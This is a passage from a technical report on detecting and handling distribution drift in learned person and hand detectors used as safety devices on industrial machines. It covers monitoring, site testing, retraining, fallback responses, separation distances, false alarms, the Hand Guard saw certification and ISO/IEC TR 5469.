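Someone therefore has to supply correct answers, at least occasionally. Most published drift detectors assume that a correct answer arrives immediately for every input. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) call this assumption unrealistic in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes labelling only part of the data as the more practical compromise.

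Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, make a few labels go further. A second model provides provisional labels for the unlabelled inputs, and the true labels correct its bias:

estimated error = provisional error on unlabelled inputs + (true error − provisional error) on labelled inputs.

In one experiment, researchers gradually added noise to small photographs, with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error since the start crossed the permitted limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800, and one that used no labels raised none during the test. At one step per hour, a delay of 160 steps is almost a week. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing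 a smaller chance would lengthen the delay.

For a person detector, which images are labelled matters as much as how many. If 1% of images show a person and the model misses 5% of people, a random sample of 1,000 images contains about ten people and probably no miss. Labelling the same number of images from moments when a light barrier or door contact reacted would yield far more people. Labelling only images in which the model found someone would be useless for counting misses.

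### Tests with a known target

A plant can also create its own labelled data. Users of portable gas detectors expose the detectors to a gas of known concentration, and a person or dummy can cross a camera's field of view along a marked path. The table-saw camera system has a start-up test.

How often such a test must run depends on how quickly a fault could hurt someone. If faults occur at random and the test runs every T hours, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. If a gas sensor fails once a year and staff test it weekly, it is out of action for about 84 of the year's 8,760 hours, so a leak at a random time has roughly a 1% chance of occurring while the sensor isn't working. Daily tests reduce this to 0.14%. If people approach a robot arm ten times an hour, they make 840 approaches in the same 84 hours. A weekly test can't protect them, and the test has to run several times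 between approaches. One way to do this is to keep a target permanently in view, though this checks only that the model still recognises that target in that place.

For slow drift, the plant also needs a margin below the allowed limit. Suppose a sensor may lose at most 20% of its sensitivity and loses up to 3% a month, and the monthly test has an error of up to 2%. Staff should then recalibrate or replace the sensor when a test shows a loss of more than 15%, because the true loss could otherwise exceed 20% before the next test.

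A single successful test is weak evidence that a system still works. A system that misses 20% of people passes a one-person test 80% of the time and a ten-person test 11% of the time. Short tests therefore find a dead camera or one that has moved far out of position, but not a miss rate that has risen from 1% to 3%.

### Tests at the site and a record of changes

Drift monitors compare later data with a reference period, so they can't reveal that the model worked badly at the site from the first day. The large drops in performance on new bearings and new workers are a good reason to test at each site before use, with the cameras and workwear used there and in the least favourable light. By the rule of three, 300 independent test crossings without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss probability is below about 1%. The crossings should include people who crouch, carry boxes and stand at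 the edge of the picture, because average results from easy crossings are weak evidence of how well the model detects them.

A logbook of workplace changes may be the cheapest way to detect drift. Staff usually know in advance when new overalls will arrive, while a statistical test could take days to detect the change. The log also helps staff choose a remedy. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) notes that responding effectively requires knowing what kind of drift has occurred, for example whether it will recur, and that current detectors give little help with this.

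| Change | Likely effect | What to check before work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| New lamps, windows or a night shift | Images look different | Crossings at the darkest and brightest times; the monitor's threshold |
| New workwear or protective suits | People look different | Crossings in the new clothing, including unusual postures |
| Moved walkway, shelf or machine | More approaches, new background, new blind spots | Approaches per hour and the failure rate based on them; crossings from every direction |
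| Replaced, moved or cleaned camera | All images may change | Position and focus; the full site test after a replacement or move |
| New exposure limit for a gas | The correct answers change | Alarm limit and labels; a test with known gas |

### New data and retraining

Once a plant has confirmed harmful drift, the obvious remedy is to collect and label examples from the new conditions, then retrain the model. These examples should include a random sample as well as flagged images, because the monitor may have missed the model's worst errors. If only the inputs have changed, the old examples are still correct and worth keeping, especially if the old conditions will return next summer. After a concept shift, however, some old labels are wrong, and training on them would teach the model the outdated rule.

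Some corrections need no new labels. Domain adaptation is the general name for methods that fit a model to new conditions using data from the old ones. In a covariate shift, developers can give each old example the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

If the share of images with glare rises from 5% to 40%, glare images get a weight of 8 and the others a weight of 0.63. With these weights, the average error on the old data matches the expected error on the new data. The weighted estimate is less precise because only 50 of 1,000 old images have glare, so the weighted set gives about the same precision as 280 equally weighted images. For an input that the old data don't contain, such as an image of a fire suit, p_old(x) is zero and weighting can't help.

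A prior shift can be even simpler to correct. If the share of images with a person rises from 2% to 20%, the odds that an image shows a person rise by a factor of about 12. A confidence of 10% that was accurate before the shift should then become 58%, and the developer can make this correction without changing the model. Both corrections require the developer to have identified the kind of shift correctly.

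Other methods train the network until a classifier can no longer distinguish the features of old images from those of new ones. This reduces the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but it can also give different kinds of objects similar features, such as crouching people in the new hall and pallets in the old one. Labelled images from the new hall are the only reliable way to detect this.

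### What an update can break

Retraining changes the weights that the model uses for every image, including images it already handled well. Suppose the old model misses 50 of 1,000 people in a test and the new one misses 30. The new model may detect 38 of the people the old one missed but miss 18 whom the old one detected. If the developer trains only on recent data, performance on older situations can get much worse because nothing in the training preserves it, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

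Developers need to compare the old and new models person by person as well as by their averages. A regression test does this with a fixed set of cases, which should cover every condition in the operational design domain and every miss the plant has found. If the new model detects all of 300 randomly chosen people whom the old model detected, it probably misses fewer than 1% of the people the old model detects. A team that tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best score has partly fitted the model to the test, so it needs some new cases each time.

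The rest of the system needs new tests too, including the monitor's thresholds and the response time on which the protective distance depends. Evidence from operation applies only to the old version, so a team that has recorded 300,000 approaches without a miss starts again from zero with the new model, unless it stored the images and can replay them. Running the new version alongside the old one for some weeks before the switch, without giving it control of the machine, replaces part of that evidence.

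### Frozen models and models that learn in use

A frozen model keeps behaving as it did in the test while the workplace gradually changes. Letting the model keep learning in use can help it adapt to these changes, but each update makes it different from the version that was tested. European machinery law treats such self-evolving behaviour separately.

A model that keeps learning in use poses a further danger if it labels its own training data. If it misses a worker in a grey coat, it learns from that image as an example of an empty floor and becomes more likely to miss similar workers. Its accuracy, measured against its own labels, would look excellent throughout. Labels from an independent source, such as a light barrier, would help to stop these errors from reinforcing themselves.

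A sensible compromise for a safety function is to collect data continuously but release new versions only occasionally, each after a full set of tests and with the old version ready to restore quickly. Small automatic adjustments between releases can be acceptable if their range is narrow enough to test in advance. For example, a camera may adjust its exposure between two fixed limits if the developer has tested the model at both limits and in between.

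The same caution applies to the drift monitor. Suppose staff replace its reference batch every week with the latest 500 images, while dust lowers the average brightness by 0.5 a week. The true gap between one week's distribution and the next is only about 0.02, far below the limit of 0.086. Most weekly tests will detect no change, and the few alarms in a year will look like the false alarms that a test at the 5% level produces anyway. After a year the brightness will have fallen by 26, or 2.6 standard deviations. Also comparing each new batch with the one from the original site test would have revealed the dust within a couple of months.

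## What should a machine do when its monitor raises an alarm?

A drift alarm can wait for a technician, but an alarm about the current camera image may need a response within a fraction of a second. The table lists the main options.

| Response | Safe if | Unsafe if |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The machine is harmless at rest and can stop in time | Stopping tips a load, traps someone or upsets a process |
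| Slow down | Contact at the lower speed would not injure anyone, or something still detects people | Nothing detects the person, and the slower machine can still injure them |
| Widen the protected zone | The model still detects people, but later or less precisely | The model does not detect the person at that distance |
| Hand over to a conventional sensor | The sensor covers the whole danger zone | The sensor has blind spots or the same fault |
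| Call a human | The machine is already in a safe state, or the danger develops slowly | Someone could get hurt before the human reacts |

Slowing down can be enough. ISO 13855, the standard on how far protective devices must be from a danger zone, notes that a machine can reach the intended risk reduction while its parts are still moving. Widening the protective zone helps if blur makes the model detect people more slowly or locate them less accurately. But if the model cannot detect people more than two metres away, a five-metre zone protects no better than a two-metre one.

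An alarm rarely identifies which of these problems the model has. The default response should therefore not depend on the model.

### When stopping is dangerous

Machine controls usually reach a safe state by cutting the power. *Fault tolerance in machinery safety*, from the German safety equipment maker Pilz, calls this the right choice for machines that are safe once they stop. Some machines remain dangerous after they stop. For example, an arm that stops while pressing a hand against a fixture may keep the hand trapped.

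A forklift with a raised load can tip forward if it brakes hard. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Forklift stability* traces the danger to a base that is small compared with the height of the load's centre of gravity. For a rigid truck, the limit on deceleration is

a = g · l / h,

where g is 9.8 m/s², l is the horizontal distance from the front axle back to the centre of gravity of truck and load together, and h is the height of that centre. With l = 0.5 m and h = 1 m, the truck can brake at up to 4.9 m/s² and stop from 3 m/s in 0.9 m. If the raised load doubles h, the limit halves and the stopping distance grows to 1.8 m. The practical limit is lower still, because the load may come off the forks first, as the manual *Structure and stability of the lift truck* warns. It is safer to limit the truck's speed whenever the load is up, so that gentle braking is enough when an alarm comes.

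Some industrial processes are safe only while they keep running, and others must pass through several states before they reach a safe one, according to Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state?*. For example, a general stop that shuts off the cooling pump could make a heat-producing reaction more dangerous. Phoenix Contact, an automation supplier, describes process plants that could finish certain steps in a degraded state, with a deadline for returning to a safe state.

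In a white paper, ZVEI questions the "dogma of stopping as quickly as possible" for machines and looks for ways to keep them running after a fault without unacceptable risk. A white paper published by Pilz lists three such ways: running for a limited time, running indefinitely with complementary measures, and running indefinitely with additional safety functions.

The first option suits a hardware fault better than an alarm about unfamiliar inputs. If one of two channels breaks and the other fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the chance that the second also fails during eight more hours of operation is about 0.008%. If a camera with a learned model is the only detector, there is no second channel, and the model may already be failing to detect someone. Continued operation then requires one of the other two options.

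### Response time and distance

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula from the standard's 2024 edition for the minimum distance between a protective device's detection zone and the danger zone:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z.

- K is the speed of approach, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for arms and hands.
- T is the total response time. It covers the safety controls, the time the machine takes to stop, and a tolerance.
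- D_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the device before it reacts.
- Z covers effects such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes.

Suppose an arm with a reach of 1 m has a response time of 0.4 s. Leaving out D_DS and Z, the distance is 1,600 mm/s × 0.4 s = 640 mm. If the system relies on the argument that a miss is improbable over nine consecutive frames, detection can take up to 0.9 s longer at ten frames per second, which adds 1.44 m. This increases the distance to 2.08 m and the protected circle around the arm, including its reach, from about 8 to 30 square metres.

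One detection is enough to stop the arm, so it doesn't have to wait for all nine frames. But the distance must protect a person whom the model first detects in the ninth frame, because the failure calculation counts that person as detected. A camera with 30 frames per second would cut the delay to 0.3 s and the extra distance to 0.48 m, but frames taken so close together are more alike, so a miss is more likely to repeat. The standard also doesn't cover running, jumping or falling.

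If the machine moves, the formula gains a term for the distance that the hazard travels:

S_M = v₀ · T − (d/2) · t_m² + (a/2) · t_c².

Here v₀ is the starting speed, d the deceleration, t_m the braking time, a any acceleration before braking begins, and t_c the response time of the safety controls. For example, suppose a vehicle moving at constant speed takes 0.3 s to respond and then brakes at 2 m/s². At 2 m/s, the vehicle and a person walking toward it together cover 3.68 m before it stops. At 0.5 m/s, they cover 1.09 m. A vehicle that slows down can therefore remain useful when the model detects people only at short range.

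### Alarms that come too late

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested whether alarms leave enough time to prevent harm. The researchers simulated a robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target, controlled by a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error. They counted a run as critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. Under the training conditions, the agent succeeded in 99 of 100 runs, and no run was critical.

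They then changed the task in five ways, with 100 runs each. To find out which critical events were preventable, they replayed each one and froze the arm at earlier and earlier moments until the box no longer fell. The last three columns of the table are for PEDM, the detector with the best average. It predicts what should happen next and raises an alarm if the prediction is too far off.

| Change | Critical runs | Preventable by freezing the arm | AUROC | Critical runs with an alarm in time | False-positive rate |
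|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 78% | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 98% | 81% | 98% |
| Box close to the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 77% | 75% | 52% |
| Box moving by itself | 68 | 27 | 98% | 29% | 100% |

Measured by AUROC, which averaged 89% to 90%, the three detectors in the study were good at telling changed conditions from familiar ones. But on average they raised an alarm in time in only 52% to 65% of the critical runs, and their false-positive rates were 81% to 85%. Most of these false positives correctly indicated a change, but they counted as false because the arm would have handled the change.

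The heavy box looks like any other until the arm lifts it. To prevent a drop, the arm had to freeze an average of about 19 time steps before it, which left little time to notice the weight. A detector that compared single states with the training data, without modelling motion, raised the alarm in time for only 10% of these drops, but it did best of the three detectors on boxes near the table's edge.

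Some of the shortfall comes from the fallback, because freezing the arm does not stop a box that moves by itself. Even a perfect detector would therefore have been in time for only 40% of those critical runs, and for 84% on average across the five changes. A fallback that set the box down might have prevented more.

The alarm threshold probably added to the false positives. Haider and colleagues set it so that 1% of time steps in familiar runs would trigger an alarm. If a run has 50 steps and the alarms are independent, about 40% of familiar runs would have at least one false alarm.

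The percentages come from one simulated task with no people in it, so they can't be used to estimate performance in a factory. Still, a buyer who sees only an AUROC of 98% could be getting the detector that raised the alarm in time for 29% of the drops. The share of dangerous events that the monitor and the intended fallback prevent together is a more useful figure.

### The cost of false alarms

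At the usual threshold, a monitor flags 5% of familiar frames, or 1,800 an hour at ten frames per second. Flags often come in runs, so the machine stops fewer times than that. If each patch of glare lasts 30 seconds and causes 300 flags in a row, there are six stops an hour. An arm that restarts ten seconds after the last flag is then stopped for four minutes an hour. If a worker instead needs two minutes after the last flag to walk over, check the area and press reset, the arm is stopped for 15 minutes an hour.

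Scattered flags would be worse. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the probability of ten seconds without a flag would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the arm would hardly ever run. Requiring five flags in a row before a stop would prevent most of these stops, but it would add 0.4 s to the response time and 64 cm to the separation distance. Limiting the arm to one 30-second stop per eight-hour shift would require the monitor to flag no more than about 0.1% of frames.

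Unnecessary stops may also tempt workers to defeat a safeguard by bypassing it or switching it off. For DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the IFA surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. Respondents estimated that people defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, either permanently or for certain tasks. The true share could be quite different, because the estimate is based on the impressions of people who chose to take part. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeating safeguards.

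The reasons people give for defeating safeguards are consistent with interruptions being a cause. In the IFA survey, 63.3% named troubleshooting as a task for which people most often defeat safeguards. DGUV reports that in an older German survey, from 2004, 43% of the reasons given concerned saving time or producing more. There is less direct evidence about false alarms. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* lists false alarms, trips and restarts as one of 72 possible incentives for bypassing. But when safety staff at four companies applied the list to their own machines, none of them selected that item. Their safeguards were mostly guards, fences and light curtains, which probably raise fewer false alarms than a learned monitor would.

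Cameras could make people less likely to defeat safeguards. In the IFA survey, 72.4% thought that intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machines, would help. Only 14.9% said that people often or permanently defeat protective devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. The report attributes this to how little such devices get in the way. A camera that stops the arm at every change in the light would lose that advantage.

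Warnings that rely on a person to react have a similar problem, because people can get used to them. In an experiment described in *Measuring Habituation to Auditory Warnings Using Behavioral and Physiological Data* (2024), participants operated simulated construction equipment and pressed a brake pedal whenever they heard a warning. Their reactions slowed as the warnings repeated. Kim, Yan and colleagues, in *Road Construction Workers’ Boredom Susceptibility, Habituation to Warning Alarms, and Accident Proneness*, name habituation to vehicle alarms as a major reason why construction vehicles hit road workers. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

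The effect of false alarms on drivers is less clear. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to respond, but also studies in which drivers responded about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one of these studies, false alarms had a benefit because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

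### What the learned model may control

A model's misses are more dangerous if its output can cancel a stop than if it can only add slowdowns or stops. Suppose a conventional laser scanner stops an arm whenever anything comes within two metres. If a learned model may only slow the arm earlier, for people further away, a miss leaves the scanner's protection intact. The process runs more smoothly, but the scanner still stops the arm for every automated guided vehicle (AGV) that comes within range. If the model may cancel the scanner's stop when it recognises an AGV, production improves more, but the scanner no longer protects a person whom the model mistakes for an AGV.

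A third possibility is to have conventional controls enforce limits on speed, force and reach, and let the model control the arm within those limits. If the limits alone make contact harmless, the model's errors only reduce production. But such limits also make the arm slow and weak.

Scholz and colleagues recommend several layers of safeguards for vehicles. The first layer checks the model's inputs and confidence. Backup controllers and rule-based logic around the model take over if its output doesn't match the expected behaviour, and a manager for the whole vehicle coordinates the change to a safe mode. A backup can also be a second sensor. MHL News describes a product concept for AGVs in which a separate safety camera covers the area if the connection to the vehicle's laser scanner fails, so that the vehicle stops only for a real hazard. This works if the camera covers everywhere the scanner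 would have covered.

### Redundancy and common failures

The motion detection in the Munich robot cell, which Kurzidem and colleagues took from classical computer vision, needs no training images of people, so a fire suit or a crouching posture affects it much less. Depth images make it more stable. But it can't detect someone who keeps still, and it also responds to moving AGVs. A designer could set the system to ignore motion where the learned model has recognised an AGV, but then the motion detector wouldn't help if the model had mistaken a person for an AGV.

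A second learned model tends to miss the same people as the first, just as the members of an ensemble do, so adding one may not solve the problem, even though it looks simpler. Even detectors trained on different data sets can both struggle to detect people who crouch or lie down, because the usual data sets show mostly upright people. Developers also often start from the same pretrained networks, and a dirty lens affects every model that uses that camera.

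Let p(x) be the share of approaches of kind x, and m₁(x) and m₂(x) the two detectors' miss probabilities for that kind. If their misses are otherwise independent,

P(both miss) = Σ p(x) · m₁(x) · m₂(x).

Suppose each model misses 0.1% of people in ordinary postures, who make up 95% of approaches, and 20% of people in other postures. Each model's average miss rate is then 1.1%, so if misses were independent, both models would miss the same person in 1.1% × 1.1% ≈ 0.012% of approaches. The formula gives 0.2%, about 17 times as many, because nearly all the misses fall on the same 5% of approaches.

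The second model could be replaced with a motion detector that misses 5% of people, whatever their posture. Alone, the detector misses more than four times as many people as the model. But the pair would miss only 1.1% × 5% ≈ 0.055% of people, about a quarter as many as the two learned models together. This advantage would disappear if the people the model misses were also the ones who keep still, as may happen when a worker crouches to make a repair.

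The system has to stop if either detector detects a person, so it also stops for false alarms from both. Stopping only when both detect a person would reduce false alarms, but a miss by either one would then be enough to endanger someone.

### Handing over to a human

A person cannot take over in time to prevent a collision that is a second away. In the five seconds a supervisor might need to notice an alarm, look at the screen and press a button, someone walking toward a robot arm covers 8 m. The machine therefore has to reach a safe state by itself, and the supervisor can then decide when it may restart. For slower dangers, such as a gas sensor losing sensitivity, calling a human may be a sufficient first response.

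A driver is already at the controls but may have come to depend on the detector. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* notes that people rely more on automation they trust. Drivers are therefore most likely to over-rely on a detector that has worked well for months.

Suppose a driver who looks over their shoulder misses 10% of the people behind the vehicle, and a detector misses 5%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.5%. If the driver stops looking, the miss rate rises to 5%, which is still half what it was without the detector. Then the vehicle moves to a dusty site, where the detector misses 30%. A driver who still looks would miss 3% with the detector's help, but one who has stopped looking would miss 30%, three times as many as a driver who looks and has no detector.

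An alarm warning that the detector has become unreliable could prompt the driver to start looking again. It is most useful if it comes on before the vehicle moves and is rare enough for the driver to take it seriously.

ISO 13855 requires additional measures against an unexpected restart if a person can stand completely inside the protected area. A robot arm that restarts as soon as its monitor stops raising alarms could hit someone the model still doesn't detect. If dirt on the lens caused the alarm, a supervisor checking through the same camera may also miss that person, so the reset button should be somewhere with a direct view of the whole area.

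## Can a learned detector be approved as a protective device?

Hand Guard, a camera system for table saws, is the best-known learned detector in workshops. German test bodies accept it only as an addition to conventional protection. Their reasons apply to any detector that may be used around people, clothing or lighting missing from its training data.

### The Hand Guard table saw

On a sliding table saw, operators push wood past the blade with their hands close to it. The required protective device is a guard above the blade, which keeps hands away and protects the operator from chips and sawdust. According to IFA, operators often adjust the guard wrongly, and serious hand injuries still occur.

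Counts of these accidents differ widely. IFA cites 177 accidents on table-based circular saws in trade and industry from 2014 to 2017, or about 44 a year. The saw's maker, Altendorf (2022), mentions up to 120 reportable accidents a month in Germany on sliding table saws. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither is a good baseline for measuring how many injuries the cameras prevent.

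Hand Guard uses two cameras to film the area around the blade and a model that detects hands in the images. If the model detects a hand in the danger zone, the saw lowers the blade beneath the table within a fraction of a second. A slipping hand can move at 2 m/s, so if detection and lowering together took a quarter of a second, the hand would travel 50 cm. The system therefore has to react while the hand is still well away from the blade. Lowering the blade damages neither the wood nor the saw, so the operator can soon continue with the same piece.

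No standard for such a system existed. In 2019 BGHM, the German accident insurer for woodworking and metalworking, asked IFA to evaluate Altendorf's concept, and the two organizations wrote the requirements. Altendorf commissioned BGHM to examine and certify the complete saw. According to Altendorf, the system had to work at hand speeds of up to 2 m/s, meet performance level (PL) c, and detect hands with adequate reliability.

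IFA first checked the specification and then, by May 2022, the finished system. Its tests varied skin colour, dirt on the skin, tattoos, lighting and hand position. These are in effect tests for covariate shift, but they cover only changes the testers thought of. For example, IFA's published list does not mention bandages or missing fingers, though a joinery may well employ someone with either.

A start-up test covers part of that gap by preventing the blade from starting until the system has detected both of the operator's hands. If the model never recognises a particular person's hands, because of a tattoo that no training image resembled or a lamp that has failed, the saw stays off. The test is weaker against misses that depend on posture. A model that missed each hand in 20% of images, independently, would still find both in a single pair of images 64% of the time. The test also covers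 the hands only as they are at that moment, so it does not check dark gloves that an operator puts on after passing it with bare hands. IFA recommends that a second person at the saw check by hand that the system detects them too. The model does not change during use, so it does not learn from these tests.

### Why the blade guard had to stay

The system passed IFA's examination, but IFA classed it as an assistance system. Classing it as a protective device would have required proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, and IFA considers such proof impossible for a system that relies on machine learning. The blade guard therefore remains compulsory, and BGHM certified the cameras only in combination with one model of saw.

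A light barrier can meet such a requirement much more easily than a learned detector, because it reacts to any opaque object large enough to block the beam. A test with a rod of the right thickness therefore also covers gloved, tattooed or bandaged hands, whereas no single test object can represent all hands for a learned detector.

IFA's demand is stricter than a performance level, which permits a small rate of dangerous failures. The system had to meet PL c, a grade for safety functions, yet it did not count as a safety function. The grade probably covers only the electronics and the mechanism that lowers the blade, since Altendorf lists the reliability of hand detection as a separate condition. If so, PL c would limit dangerous hardware failures to fewer than 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour but would not count systematic failures, such as the model failing to recognise a glove.

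The examination established that the system worked under the test conditions, and IFA describes the approval as a way to gain practical experience in the field. The examination does not support Altendorf's much stronger claim that the system could prevent the reported accidents "almost completely". Comparing injuries per operating hour on saws with and without the cameras would provide better evidence.

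Altendorf's *Fraunhofer IPA study on two current safety assistance systems* (2023) describes a later test in which a German engineering institute compared the camera system with a capacitive one, which reacts to human tissue a few millimetres from the blade. The institute moved test pieces toward the blade at 0.2 to 2.0 m/s. Both systems detected them and lowered the blade, but only the camera system avoided damage in every test. A capacitive system has almost no time to react at the highest speed, because a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 5 mm in 2.5 milliseconds.

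Altendorf does not say who commissioned the comparison. The result is plausible whoever paid for it, but it concerns what happens after a system has detected a test piece, so it provides little evidence about hands that the model might fail to recognise. The capacitive sensor may have an advantage there, because it responds to tissue and needs no training images.

Altendorf has delivered a new generation of the system since August 2025. Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) lists a larger database for the model, fewer unintended triggers, recognition of suitable gloves, a laser that marks the monitored zone, and an option to switch the function off temporarily for certain tasks. Reducing unintended triggers can increase misses, and Altendorf gives no miss rates for either version. It also does not say whether a test body examined the new version, which the 2022 tests do not cover.

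### What the German test bodies ask for

IFA's verdict follows a general policy. DGUV Test, the testing and certification network of the German accident insurers, set out ten principles in April 2021, and this edition appears to be the latest. Several of the principles in DGUV Test's *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) deal with changes between training and use:

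- Designers should prefer conventional technology if it can do the task.
- An AI-based assistance system does not count as a safety function.
- A system that keeps learning during use must not endanger a safety function.
- The training data must be complete and varied. A system for identifying people, for example, needs images of people who differ in height, shape, skin colour and facial features.
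- The maker must tell operators where the system's limits lie and, if possible, warn them when they approach those limits.
- The maker must observe how the system behaves in the field.

The last principle comes closest to a policy on distributional shift. DGUV Test reasons that nobody can fully specify such a system's use or surroundings in advance, that people vary greatly in appearance, and that the surroundings can change later. Manufacturers should therefore look for rare cases before sale, keep collecting information afterwards, including public information about similar products, and check whether any risk has become unacceptable.

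The duty to warn operators about limits is hard to fulfil for a learned detector. Hand Guard's laser can show where the monitored zone ends, but the maker cannot tell operators how unusual a glove has to be before the model can't handle it, because the maker does not know.

DGUV Test says its preference for conventional technology reflects the state of the art and may have to change. The position had changed little four years later. *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz* (Beckers, 2025), an article in the DGUV's magazine, argues that classical methods cannot rigorously prove learned systems safe, because tiny changes in the conditions can alter a model's decision and no test can cover every scenario. Beckers expects such a proof to become more likely as research and standards advance.

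In the meantime, German test bodies certify assistance systems under the test principle GS-BAU-70. Under this principle, the systems formally don't count toward the risk reduction that the machine requires, so they can only supplement existing protection. They must still work reliably, make their limits clear to operators and create no new hazards. The principle is not specific to AI and contains no technical requirements for learned models, so the test body and the manufacturer have to agree case by case on a test for unfamiliar inputs.

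### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

The main international text is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that established functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, but it does classify AI by what it is used for and how far existing methods can assess it.

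The table applies its answers to the first question to machines like those in earlier sections.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Belongs to the safety system and can make its decisions | A person detector that stops a robot arm |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A diagnostic program that reports a dirty lens |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers only during development | A tool that generates code for a stop function, or one that suggests test cases |
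| C | Lies outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | The Hand Guard cameras on a saw with a blade guard |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A route planner on a separate controller |

Level C includes AI that provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. It also includes AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, such as a model that slows a robot before the laser scanner would stop it.

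For the second question, there are three classes. Engineers can assess a Class I component fully with existing standards. A Class II component requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. One product can contain components of several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

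A person detector that stops a robot arm could therefore be approved in principle if it belongs to Class II and the additional methods are good enough. To judge the methods, TR 5469 proposes that engineers choose the properties the system needs, find methods that test each property, and set a criterion for every method. For a robot cell, one property might be that the detector works in any permitted work clothes. The method might be a series of test crossings, and the criterion might be an upper limit on the miss rate. The engineers then have to show that the criteria together keep the risk acceptable.

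The classification is stricter on assistance systems than German practice. It offers no suitable set of methods for a Class III model at any level from A1 to C, so keeping the blade guard does not by itself make such a model acceptable. Existing standards suffice for every class only at level D, where the model cannot affect safety. Learning during use is also acceptable only at level D.

TR 5469 advises developers to look for possible sources of drift during the risk analysis and to design the model so that its outputs stay safe even on unknown inputs. In one of its examples, a model uses distance readings to determine how close an operator may come to a machine. If the plant speeds up the machine, the safe distance increases, but the readings look the same as before. The document recommends drift detection but notes that monitoring and updating create other problems, such as deciding when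 an update is safe and noticing when one has failed.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in three parts, will build on this work. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 will give examples. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series.

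None of the three parts appears to be in force yet. ISO and IEC registered Part 1 and Part 2 as projects in May 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. Once the series is published, test bodies should no longer have to write their own requirements for each product, as BGHM and IFA did for the saw. Manufacturers will still have to provide evidence that each detector meets the series' requirements.

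### Unfamiliar inputs in a safety argument

That evidence usually takes the form of a safety case, a documented chain of arguments that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. The University of York review by Hodge and colleagues describes how out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can contribute at each stage. The examples in the table are for a robot cell.

| Stage | Contribution of OOD detection | Example |
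|---|---|---|
| Specification | A measurable requirement for the monitor | A maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum detection rate |
| Data collection | A search for gaps and misplaced images | The data contain almost nobody crouching |
| Testing | A criterion for release | The monitor flags many permitted scenes, so the team collects more data or narrows the permitted conditions |
| Operation | Evidence that the assumptions still hold | Alarms become more frequent, and the team reopens the safety case |

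Hodge and colleagues require numbers in the first row, because a developer cannot verify a demand for "a robust OOD detector". They also call for testers independent of the developers and a safety case that the operator keeps up to date for as long as the system runs.

A simple calculation shows how much such an argument asks of the monitor. Let u be the share of approaches to the arm that involve unfamiliar inputs, m the model's miss probability on familiar ones, q its miss probability on unfamiliar ones, and d the share of the latter misses that the monitor catches in time. Ignoring any help from the monitor on familiar inputs, the probability of an undetected approach is

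P = (1 − u) · m + u · q · (1 − d).

Suppose tests have shown that m is 0.00001, that 1% of approaches are unfamiliar, and that the model misses half of those. If a monitor catches 90% of these misses, the second term is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 50 times the first. The monitor would have to catch 99.8% of them to make the two terms equal. To show that it does with 95% confidence, it would have to be tested on about 1,500 independent model misses on unfamiliar inputs and catch every one.

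The monitors in earlier sections fall far short of this. The three combined for aircraft landing caught about half of the detector's errors, and the monitor trained on missed people caught at least two thirds of the misses on ordinary photographs. A team can also only guess u, how often something unforeseen will happen, and it can measure d only with unfamiliar inputs that it has thought of and staged.

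Hodge and colleagues also doubt that probabilistic assessment can cover the many situations that each occur rarely. Very few of the papers they reviewed measured computing time, and even fewer measured the worst-case time, which a designer needs to calculate a protective distance. They consider some common approximations of ensembles and Bayesian methods adequate only for testing and for systems with a low safety integrity level.

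OOD detection is therefore useful in a safety case mainly for finding gaps before release and for noticing when conditions have changed. It is currently too weak to be the only defence against a missed person. A conventional sensor covering the same area could replace the monitor in the formula, and its value of d would be much better founded.

### The case for statistical approval

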